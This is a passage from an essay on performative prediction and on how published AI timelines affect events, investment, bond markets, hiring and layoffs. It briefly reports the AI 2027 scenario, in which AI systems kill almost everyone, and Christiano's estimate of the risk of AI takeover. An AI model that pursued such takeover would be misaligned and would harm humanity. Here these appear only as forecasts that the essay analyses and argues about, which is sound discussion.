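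Randomising matters because a single stable model may not exist. Even when one does, it can be hard to find once ε exceeds γ/β. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the search is then among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class with no known fast general method.

### Learning, steering and power

An owner can lower a model's performative risk by predicting the current population better or by changing the population. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these by comparing a new model θ with the model φ already in use:

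PR(θ) = R(θ, φ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(θ, φ)]

They call reducing the first term "learning." This term is the new model's error on existing data, and it is the only one that ordinary training works on. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by the population's reaction to the new model, and they call reducing it "steering." Steering describes an effect on the data, and a model can have that effect even if nobody chose the model for that reason.

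Suppose the coin's owner is using the stable model and considers switching to the optimal one. On existing records, the optimal model has an error of 0.197 and the stable model 0.179, so a standard test would reject the switch. After the switch, the new predictions change how the coins land, and the optimal model's error falls by 0.027 to 0.170. An owner who tests models only on past data will therefore not discover that steering outcomes can lower the error, but one who deploys several models and keeps whichever scores best could discover it by accident.

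How much an owner can gain from steering depends on how much the population reacts. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define performative power as the largest average change that a firm could cause in its participants by changing its predictor:

P = the maximum, over the predictors f open to the firm, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

Here z(u) describes participant u now, and z_f(u) describes the same participant if the firm switched to predictor f. "Performative Power" proves that a model trained in the ordinary way on past data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the optimum, where P is the firm's performative power and L limits how sharply the loss can change with the data. A firm with little power can therefore gain little by steering participants.

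Investigators can estimate this power for an online platform. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report online experiments in which consistently moving a site down the search results cut the traffic to the top position by as much as 66%. They calculate that if 80% of a shopping site's search visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is in one of the top two places, Google can influence roughly 30% of that traffic. The 80% and 70% shares are illustrative assumptions, but an investigator could look up the actual figures.

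Competition reduces the gain from steering. Hardt and colleagues consider a market where each participant picks one of many identical firms at random. As the number of firms grows, the predictor they all settle on approaches a performatively stable one. If the firms colluded, they would choose the performatively optimal predictor instead.

Suppose that the coin's true chance depends on the average prediction of several firms, and that each firm picks the prediction with the lowest error given what the others do. A single firm predicts 90%, as before, when the true chance is 80%. Two firms both predict 82% when it is 78%, and ten firms predict 77.6% when it is 76.9%. With enough firms, competition removes each firm's reason to exaggerate, and the exaggeration disappears. But most of their predictions' combined influence remains, because the true chance is still 76.7% rather than the 70% it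 would be if everyone predicted 50%.

### Where AI timelines don't fit

There is little evidence for this theory, even in the settings it was built for. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) write in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that they know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. To build one, researchers would have to deploy many different models and record how the population responded to each, which is expensive and sometimes unethical. Most experiments instead take real data, such as credit records, and add an invented rule for how people react. These experiments confirm that the mathematics works, but they don't measure how strong the feedback is in a real market.

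An AI timeline departs further from the theory, because performative risk is an average over many cases, whereas a forecast that AI will reach some capability by 2030 concerns one event. The forecast's expected error can be defined, but one outcome is not enough to estimate it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw a similar contrast with macroeconomics, where a central forecast about the whole economy, rather than thousands of predictions about individuals, changes events. In this respect a timeline is closer to the forecasts economists discussed in the 1950s, and Simon's existence result applies to it more directly than the results about retraining do.

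Retraining also needs outcomes, and forecasters revise their timelines long before the outcome is known. They are responding to new test results and to each other, not refitting a model to the results of their previous forecast. Perdomo's algorithm also needs outcomes, and many of them. With a single test, his bound guarantees an average gap below ten percentage points, at 95% confidence, only after about 6,300 rounds, though the bound is conservative and a few hundred might be enough in practice. Someone could pool hundreds of smaller forecasts about AI benchmarks, but investors probably react much less to those than to a date for AGI, so a forecaster who learned how investors react to benchmark forecasts would still know little about how they react to AGI dates.

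The reaction function for timelines is unknown and probably changes over time. In the basic theory, a model has the same effect whenever its owner uses it. But a 2028 timeline published in 2022, before the boom in AI investment, reached a very different audience from the same timeline published in 2026. Some newer versions of the theory allow for memory. In one that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, a fixed share of the population stays as it was in each round while the rest adapts to the latest predictor. This suits investment, which takes years to turn into working data centres. But Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for cases where people adapt slowly and a forecaster can learn about their reactions only by publishing and waiting.

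Finally, AI forecasters compete with each other. The results about performative power probably carry over best to their timelines, because they depend on how influence is divided and not on thousands of repeated outcomes. One institute among dozens would gain little accuracy by shifting its forecast, just as one firm among ten has little reason to exaggerate about the coin. Together, the forecasts could still change the actual date. The calculation also assumes that forecasters choose independently, but many of them read the same reports and extrapolate the same trends. If the others copied one institute's forecast, that institute would have much of a monopolist's power, even without collusion.

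## Predictions, warnings, targets and plans about AI

The theory so far assumes that forecasters want to be accurate, but many people who publish dates for AI want something else. Someone who makes a prediction wants it to be accurate, while someone who gives a warning hopes it will prove wrong because people acted on it in time. A target is a goal set by people who can help to bring it about, and a plan sets out what the speaker wants others to do. The same sentence can serve different purposes depending on who says it. "AI will automate AI research by 2028" would be a prediction from most academics, a warning from a campaigner and a target from the head of an AI company.

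| Statement | Speaker's control | How publication can fulfil it | How publication can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Little | Investors and rivals speed up | Governments restrict development |
| Warning | Little | Readers see a prize and chase it | Readers take precautions, as the speaker hopes |
| Target | A lot | Staff and suppliers prepare for the same date | Regulators or opponents mobilise against it |
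| Plan | Depends on others' consent | Enough of the people it needs adopt it | Opponents organise, or one side exploits the other's restraint |

### A prediction: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. China steals the leading American company's model, which makes the AI race closer. In one ending, the companies keep racing, and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and builds AI that does what people want.

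Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their goal in *AI 2027* is accuracy. In a footnote, they note that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling effect. They say they are "emphatically" not doing this and hope the events they describe don't happen. They also wanted to influence readers. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that a story reaches more readers than an abstract argument and feels more urgent.

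Disclaiming a self-fulfilling effect does not prevent one, and the scenario found a large audience. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported almost a million visitors to the website within a few weeks, and they gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on". He apparently meant Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, whom Douthat had interviewed that month in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The scenario may have made him take a pause seriously, or the Chinese theft it describes may have made a pause look dangerous. His answer is consistent with either effect, and he may have held the same view before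 he read the scenario.

AI 2027 used a timeline that matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing in 2024, according to Lifland. He said that the median had moved later by publication, but the team kept 2027 because changing the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, and they all still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

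Their dates have since moved in both directions. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's own median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

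Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had calculated a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of that size, even with their most aggressive model. They now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

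These revisions are some evidence that the authors meant what they said in their footnote, because anyone trying to make a 2027 date come true by predicting it would have had little reason to publish later dates for several months.

### A warning: Christiano's ten per cent

Paul Christiano is an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board. He spoke as a private citizen in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), where he put the risk of AI taking over within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers moved as fast as they could. He also thought there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

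He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Otherwise, he argues, a company that paused for safety could lose its methods to a rival that wouldn't pause. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks better security would take at least some months and possibly a year. He concedes that few people share his view, but thinks a pause is reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic comes to agree with it.

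If the companies do pause and 2027 passes quietly, some people will say he was wrong, although he was trying to bring about a quiet year. A quiet year would also be very weak evidence about the size of the risk. It is 99% likely if the risk was 1% and 90% likely if the risk was 10%, so it favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1.

The warning could also backfire. A government that hears that superintelligence may be a year away, and that the companies building it have weak security, might decide to steal from them. Christiano could hardly have left out the weak security, because it is his main reason for wanting a pause now. But foreign intelligence services probably knew about it already, while many of the people who could fix it may not have felt any urgency.

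### Targets, from Moore's law to the automated researcher

In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to the Irish Examiner, he added, "We may totally fail at this goal." An outside forecaster who named the same date could affect the outcome only by persuading other people, while Altman can also assign staff and computing power to the project.

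The older example comes from the chip industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to every two years. Moore's law began as an extrapolation from a few data points, but chip companies came to treat it as a schedule. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps listing what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve, and by when.

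A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and design software at about the same time. A supplier that is ready three years before the others has no customers. The roadmaps gave suppliers a shared date, so each could invest on the assumption that the others would too. Chipmakers could assume that their competitors would keep to the schedule, which gave them a reason to keep up. This resembles the bank-run curve, where more than one forecast would be accurate, because a slower schedule might also have come true if everyone had believed in it. How much the roadmaps sped up the industry is unknown, because there is no record of how it would have developed without them.

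However, belief in a roadmap could not overcome physical limits. Roadmaps from the early 2000s projected that processor speeds would pass ten gigahertz by about 2010, but speeds stalled at around four because faster chips overheated. An AI target faces a similar limit. A chip roadmap could list the machines that the next generation would need, but such a list is harder to write for an automated researcher because some of the steps may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

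The dates that company leaders present as predictions are partly targets, because those leaders also decide how much to spend on meeting them. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

### A plan: *AI 2040*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one the authors think plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors call for an international deal and a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries scaling up slowly.

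A government that slows down alone may lose the race. It has more reason to slow down if it expects the other side to do the same and can check, which is why the scenario has the two countries open their AI research to each other. A published plan can help by giving both sides the same arrangement to expect, and it may be useful even if nobody adopts it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, suggests that voters compare politicians' proposals with the plan and demand better if those proposals lead somewhere worse.

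The plan also contains a short timeline, in which superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. This gives a reason to hurry to readers who accept that date but doubt that the two governments will ever agree.

### Should forecasters keep short timelines to themselves?

Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that by making frightening outcomes seem unavoidable, the authors made them more likely. One version of this worry leads to the conclusion that forecasters should withhold short timelines, or publish later dates than they believe. It needs four premises:

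1. People with influence over AI believe the forecast.
2. Their belief speeds up AI development.
3. Faster development is harmful.
4. Development would be slower if the forecaster kept quiet.

Some readers believe such forecasts. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that the interview with Christiano had pushed him further towards expecting enormous changes within months. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered the November revision within two days, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Other readers are unconvinced, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction". Some of those who changed their minds in November were responding to METR's evidence, which they could have read without anyone's forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that they should have changed their minds months earlier, since AI companies had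 been describing the same acceleration.

It is less clear that belief speeds up development. Investors and rivals may speed it up, but frightened legislators may not, and forecasters have been talking to legislators. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Belief may also have no effect. In a question-and-answer thread on Astral Codex Ten, one reader told the *AI 2027* team that most people they knew who took the scenario seriously had responded with "hopeless, inert despair". The team replied that it would next write recommendations for governments and companies, and *AI 2040* appeared the following year.

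People who expect AI to do far more good than harm would welcome a self-fulfilling forecast that makes it arrive sooner. But even someone who fears AI should care about how much of the time before it arrives people use to prepare. In the earlier example, AI would arrive in 2034 without a forecast, and announcing 2028 brings it forward to 2032.2. Suppose that governments would otherwise start preparing in 2031, and that the announcement makes them start in 2026. AI arrives 1.8 years sooner, but governments have 6.2 years of preparation instead of three. Publishing a forecast increases preparation time whenever it brings forward the start of preparation by more than it brings forward AI, though the extra years help little if governments spend them racing each other to build AI.

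The last premise looks the weakest for most forecasters. Company leaders, who have products to sell and capital to raise, publish short timelines anyway. If independent forecasters stopped publishing, investors would still hear from the companies, but legislators and the public would stop hearing from the people most likely to attach a warning. If forecasters instead routinely published dates three years later than they believed, readers would subtract three years once they found out, and would trust the forecasters less about everything else.

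The argument for silence is much stronger in a few special cases. Investors might follow one famous forecaster so closely that the forecast matters even among dozens of others. An insider's forecast might reveal a result that the company has kept secret. The reasoning behind a date can be more useful to a developer than the date itself if it identifies the obstacle that most needs work. In that case, the forecaster could publish the date and leave out the technical details.

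### Ways to publish a short timeline

Forecasters who publish can make their forecasts conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human researchers in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Christiano attaches a similar condition to his one-in-three estimate. The condition makes clear that the date depends on what people decide, and a successful pause would not make the forecast wrong. But if there is a pause, nobody can check what would have happened without it. The condition also covers only slowdowns. If the forecast attracts investment and AI arrives sooner as a result, the condition still holds and the forecast looks better than it was. Conditions are also easily lost. The November update has "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in its title, with no mention of a slowdown.

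A forecast that gives a range of dates is harder to mistake for a schedule. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and smaller chances in later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive that year, and the median is 2030. Similarly, a scenario built from the most likely event at each step tends to predict AGI too early. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None is likely enough to be included in the scenario. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one will happen is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and any of them could delay AI.

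Forecasters can also pair a date with a policy, so that readers who believe the date can do something other than race or despair. The November update calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Including a policy probably helps readers who haven't yet decided how to respond. Others will suspect that the forecaster chose the date to support the policy, and a reader who rejects the policy can still act on the date. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* paired similar dates with a call for the United States to stay ahead.

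In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, another forecaster, put it at about 20%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that a serious plan was needed either way. Suppose a precaution helps only if the explosion comes before 2029. At 20%, it is worth taking if its downsides are less than a fifth of the benefit it would then bring, and at 50%, if they are less than half. The two forecasters would disagree only about precautions whose downsides fall between those limits. Mowshowitz makes the related point that a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

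Some decisions depend on when superintelligence is likely to arrive. A company that needs a year to secure its systems has to know whether it probably has one year or five. But it should act much the same whether the chance of superintelligence within a year is 25% or 33%. Forecasters could therefore publish rougher numbers with little loss to decision-makers. They would lose some readers, since a story set in a particular year is more gripping than a range. It would also be harder to tell afterwards who had been right.

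## How timelines affect investment and hiring

A published timeline can change when AI arrives only if somebody believes it, invests or hires differently as a result, and so changes the pace of AI research. The effect at each step can be small. Suppose an institute raises its published estimate of the chance of some capability by 2030 from 50% to 60%. Investors raise their own estimates by three percentage points and put 2% more money into AI for each point, which buys 6% more computing power. If developers' computing power is growing fourfold every year, the extra 6% puts them about 15 days ahead of where they would have been.

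These figures are invented, but they show why a date is hard to bring forward when growth is fast. Doubling the computing power gains only six months. Delaying the date is easier, because much of the growth comes from rising spending. A sixteenfold increase takes two years at fourfold growth a year, but it would take more than eight if spending stayed flat and only the chips improved, by 40% a year. A widespread belief that AI is coming soon could therefore matter a great deal, although one more report saying so matters very little.

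### Money for chips and data centres

Shorter timelines encourage investment because revenue is worth more today if it arrives sooner. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will bring in $15 billion once AI reaches a certain capability. To an investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere, that revenue is worth $10.2 billion today if the capability is four years away, but only $7 billion if it is eight years away. The investor therefore builds only in the first case.

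Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-documented case of someone turning a timeline into an investment. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. The blog Residual Research quotes its central forecast that by the end of the decade machines "will be smarter than you or I". He then started a hedge fund with the same name and thesis. The fund had reached $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman's (2025) profile of him in *Fortune*. One of its investors told Fortune (2025) that Aschenbrenner expected AGI to have an enormous effect on the world economy, and saw investing as the only way to take full advantage of it.

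The fund grew much larger and then nearly collapsed. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* gives its peak as $45 billion, citing CNBC. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the Financial Times, reports that it managed more than $20 billion before the crisis. The figures may differ because only one counts the fund's heavy borrowing. In July 2026 AI shares fell, banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI* put the fund's loss that month at about 67%.

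Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. A dollar invested in January had therefore grown to about $5.39 by the end of June and shrunk to $1.89 three months later. In mid-November the fund managed a little over $10 billion, mostly in private companies, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic.

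Aschenbrenner clearly acted on his own forecast, and his investors at least knew about it when they gave him their money. It is much less clear whether any of this brought AI closer. When a fund buys listed shares, the money usually goes to the seller, not the company. A higher share price lets the company raise money on better terms, but nobody has measured how much his fund moved prices.

A stake in a private company can pay for chips more directly. In early 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a total of about $650 billion that year, mostly in AI. Even if the fund had paid $5 billion for its Anthropic stake, and all of it had bought computing power that nobody else would have paid for, that would have added less than 1% to the total. At fourfold annual growth, an increase of that size takes about two days. The essay may have had more influence through its other readers.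 Fortune's article said that belief in imminent AGI was sending billions of dollars into chips and data centres, but this was a commentator's inference, and companies were also buying chips to serve existing customers.

The effect of investment also depends on what it buys. Fortune (2026) found that the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and inferred that Aschenbrenner expected electricity and computing capacity to be the bottlenecks. If chip factories are already full, extra money for chips mostly raises chip prices until someone builds another factory. Money for a power station could add more usable computing capacity if finished data centres lack electricity.

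### What bond prices reveal about belief

If most investors expected transformative AI soon, interest rates should show it. In a simple textbook model, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is roughly

impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × expected growth

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose γ is 1, impatience is 1% and people expect growth of 2%, so the rate is 3%. If they came to expect 10% growth because of AI, they would see less need to save for a rich future, and the rate would rise to 11%. If they instead came to believe that AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone each year, they would also see less point in saving, and the rate would rise to 8%.

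*AGI and the EMH*, published by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish in early 2023, argued that real interest rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI within ten years. EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. One could conclude that short timelines were wrong, or that markets were wrong and anyone who believed in short timelines should borrow cheaply. The interest rate data are now almost four years old. The paper's model also leaves out the effect of uncertainty, which lowers rates by making people save more.

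The argument also implies a limit on self-fulfilling timelines, because a forecast that would persuade one investor to build might not do so if the whole market believed it. Suppose the investor in the data centre and everyone else come to expect AI in four years, and the return available elsewhere rises from 10% to 13%. The future revenue is then worth only $9.2 billion today, and the data centre no longer covers its cost.

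Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for changes in belief around the releases of new models. They tracked US government bond yields for six weeks before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the annual return from holding it until it is repaid, and it falls when the bond's price rises. Yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds.

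To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates gave a result as extreme about 4% of the time for a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 13% of the time for a window of 30. They also divided the releases by whether the median forecast date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved earlier or later around the time of the release. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell significantly only in the first group, where the corrected figures were 0.7% for the 15-day window and 4% for the 30-day window.

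This is good evidence that bond investors reacted to something about AI, but yields fell, whereas the simple model predicts that faster progress should raise them. Taken literally, the model implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations. AI might enrich people who save a lot and so want more bonds, or improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

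In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) worked from a 2025 version of their paper and complicated the result by adding open-weight models, which anyone can download. In a sample of 24 closed and 23 open-weight models, long-term yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones. When all the releases were pooled, the changes roughly cancelled out. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which weakens the case that investors were responding to timelines. Both studies assume that companies don't time their releases to coincide with other news that moves bonds.

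Lower yields could help AI companies a little. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell around the releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier. An interest rate lower by a tenth of a percentage point would save a company $100 million a year on $100 billion of debt, which is unlikely to decide whether it builds a data centre. The share prices of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and of large American companies in general barely moved.

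A boom can lower the cost of capital much more than this if it feeds on itself. In a 2006 paper about the American boom of the 1990s, Ricardo Caballero, Emmanuel Farhi and Mohamad Hammour described an economy in which optimism makes capital cheap, cheap capital funds growth, and growth supplies the savings that keep capital cheap. Such an economy can have a high-investment outcome and a low-investment one, each consistent with what investors expect, much like the 10% and 90% forecasts on the bank-run curve. Caballero (2026) returned to the subject in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*. It is harder to show that AI investment actually works this way than to show that it could.

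Economists can also infer companies' expectations from their spending. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, argue that technology companies' spending on AI, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected economic growth, though with great uncertainty. This method assumes that companies invest based on their expectations, so it can't test whether a published forecast made them invest more.

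The bond studies also do not measure the effect of a published forecast. When a new model comes out, forecasters and bond traders both learn from it, and the traders may never look at Metaculus. A cleaner test would use a forecast that reached many investors but contained no new evidence about AI.

### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, Citrini Research, a small publisher of financial analysis, posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a story written with Alap Shah in the form of a report from June 2028. In the story, AI agents replace white-collar workers, who then spend less, so companies cut costs by replacing more workers. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38% from its October 2026 peak, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. The preface, reproduced in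 OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the story "a scenario, not a prediction".

On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 1%. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) blamed the scenario and also mentioned uncertainty about tariffs. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

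There were plenty of other causes. President Trump had announced at the weekend that he would raise a new tariff from 10% to 15%. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, explained the day's fall by the tariffs and by fears about companies that AI might hurt, and did not mention Citrini at all. Individual companies had their own bad news, as reports by Choe and the television station KQ2 show:

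| Company | Fall on 23 February | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| American Express | 7.2% | The scenario named it |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | The scenario named it |
| KKR | 8.9% | The scenario named it |
| IBM | 13.2% | Anthropic said its AI could modernise old business software |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | Anthropic had released a tool that finds security flaws |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | Snow and wind had grounded flights |

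The first three rows are the best evidence that the scenario had an effect, since those companies fell six to nine times as far as the index. But Citrini presumably named them because they looked vulnerable to AI, and investors had been selling such companies for weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% in a similar sell-off on 12 February, ten days before the post. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing the named companies with others that looked just as vulnerable but did not appear in the story. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines share prices that week, but its main table leaves out 23 February because that date overlaps with another event a day later.

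The effect on the whole market, if there was one, was also brief. Rennison (2026), in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*, reported that the index rose 0.8% on Tuesday. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal that week. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarised it as accusing Citrini of ignoring basic economics.

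Even a lasting fall in American Express shares would do almost nothing to change when AI arrives. The scenario could affect that only by changing how much money goes to the companies that build AI, and it could raise or lower that amount. Readers might invest less because they expect AI to destroy its own customers' incomes, or they might buy AI shares out of fear. Chen (2026) points out in *Hedging the Singularity* that people whose jobs are at risk from AI can partly insure themselves by owning shares in the technology companies that would benefit. A pessimistic forecast about jobs could therefore make it cheaper for AI companies to raise money.

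AI shares fell sharply in October 2026, the month when the market peaks in Citrini's story. But Hedgeweek reports that investors were worried about high valuations and the cost of building data centres, whereas in the story the market crashes because AI works better than expected. SharonAI, which rents out computing power for AI and was one of Aschenbrenner's holdings, lost 58% of its value in a month. A company in that position will find it harder to pay for its next data centre. An optimistic timeline can therefore delay AI if it attracts investors who leave when profits are slow to appear. Share prices are also a poor guide to AI progress. On 10 November, just after this fall, the AI Futures Project brought forward its forecast for AI that could replace human researchers.

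### Hiring AI researchers

Short timelines also make AI researchers more valuable. A company that expects superintelligence in three years has more reason than one that expects it in thirty to pay for a researcher who might get it there a few months sooner. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the following month that superintelligence was "now in sight", so belief in a short timeline may well have been part of the reason for the offers. But Meta had also just released a disappointing model, and a company with a huge advertising business might pay that much for better AI even if it fell short of superintelligence.

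Most of this bidding moves researchers from one company to another. That speeds up the company they join and slows the one they leave, with an uncertain effect on overall progress. Overall progress is more likely to speed up when researchers gain far more computing power by moving, as those leaving universities often do. High pay also attracts newcomers, but a student who started a doctorate in 2026 because of a forecast of AGI by 2028 would still be a student in 2028. No study has measured how much of AI researchers' pay reflects timelines, or how much the extra pay has sped up research.

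### Cutting other jobs in advance

Employers can also act on a timeline by cutting jobs they expect AI to do. In January 2026, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan reported in *Harvard Business Review* on a survey of 1,006 executives. About 60% said their organisations had already reduced staff in anticipation of AI, and 21% said the reductions were large. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

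Those are shares of executives, so they don't measure how many jobs were lost. Executives also have a motive to attribute job cuts to AI, because preparing for the future sounds better to shareholders than having hired too many people. Other surveys found much smaller effects. In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked service companies in its region about the previous six months, and only 1% had laid anyone off because of AI, though 13% expected to in the next six. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

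All three surveys measure what executives report or expect. None shows that a published timeline caused a particular cut, and an executive who has watched AI write software may not need anyone's forecast to make one. Commentators have still been quick to link forecasts to layoffs. In early February 2026, the AI executive Matt Shumer published an essay warning white-collar workers, which drew 85 million views. At the end of the month, Fortune (2026) wrote that such "viral doomsday essays seemed to become reality". This is an inference from timing, and large companies usually spend more than a few weeks planning layoffs.

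Cutting jobs early can make a forecast about jobs come true even if the forecast about AI is wrong. Suppose an analyst predicts that AI will handle all of a company's customer complaints by 2028, and the company dismisses its complaints staff in 2027. The jobs are gone by the forecast date, although customers may get worse answers or none. The cuts don't themselves improve the AI, but they give the company a strong reason to buy whatever AI exists, and the developer can spend the revenue on research. That last step is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

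Companies that cut hiring because of AI can reverse the decision if the AI is not good enough. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped hiring and promoted an AI assistant that it said did the work of hundreds of customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. An early cut that goes badly could make other employers slower to adopt AI once it is good enough.

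### Why hospitals kept training radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made a well-known forecast about radiology at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. An American doctor who started training as a radiologist in 2017 would not have finished until about 2022, after the five years were up.

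In a survey of Canadian medical students published in 2019, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that anxiety about AI had put them off. If enough students had avoided the field, the forecast that AI would replace radiologists might have partly fulfilled itself, because hospitals short of radiologists would have had more reason to rely on software. Patients might also have waited longer for scan results if the software was not ready.

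That did not happen in the United States. According to a 2025 article by Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*, residency programmes offered a record 1,208 posts for new radiologists that year, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

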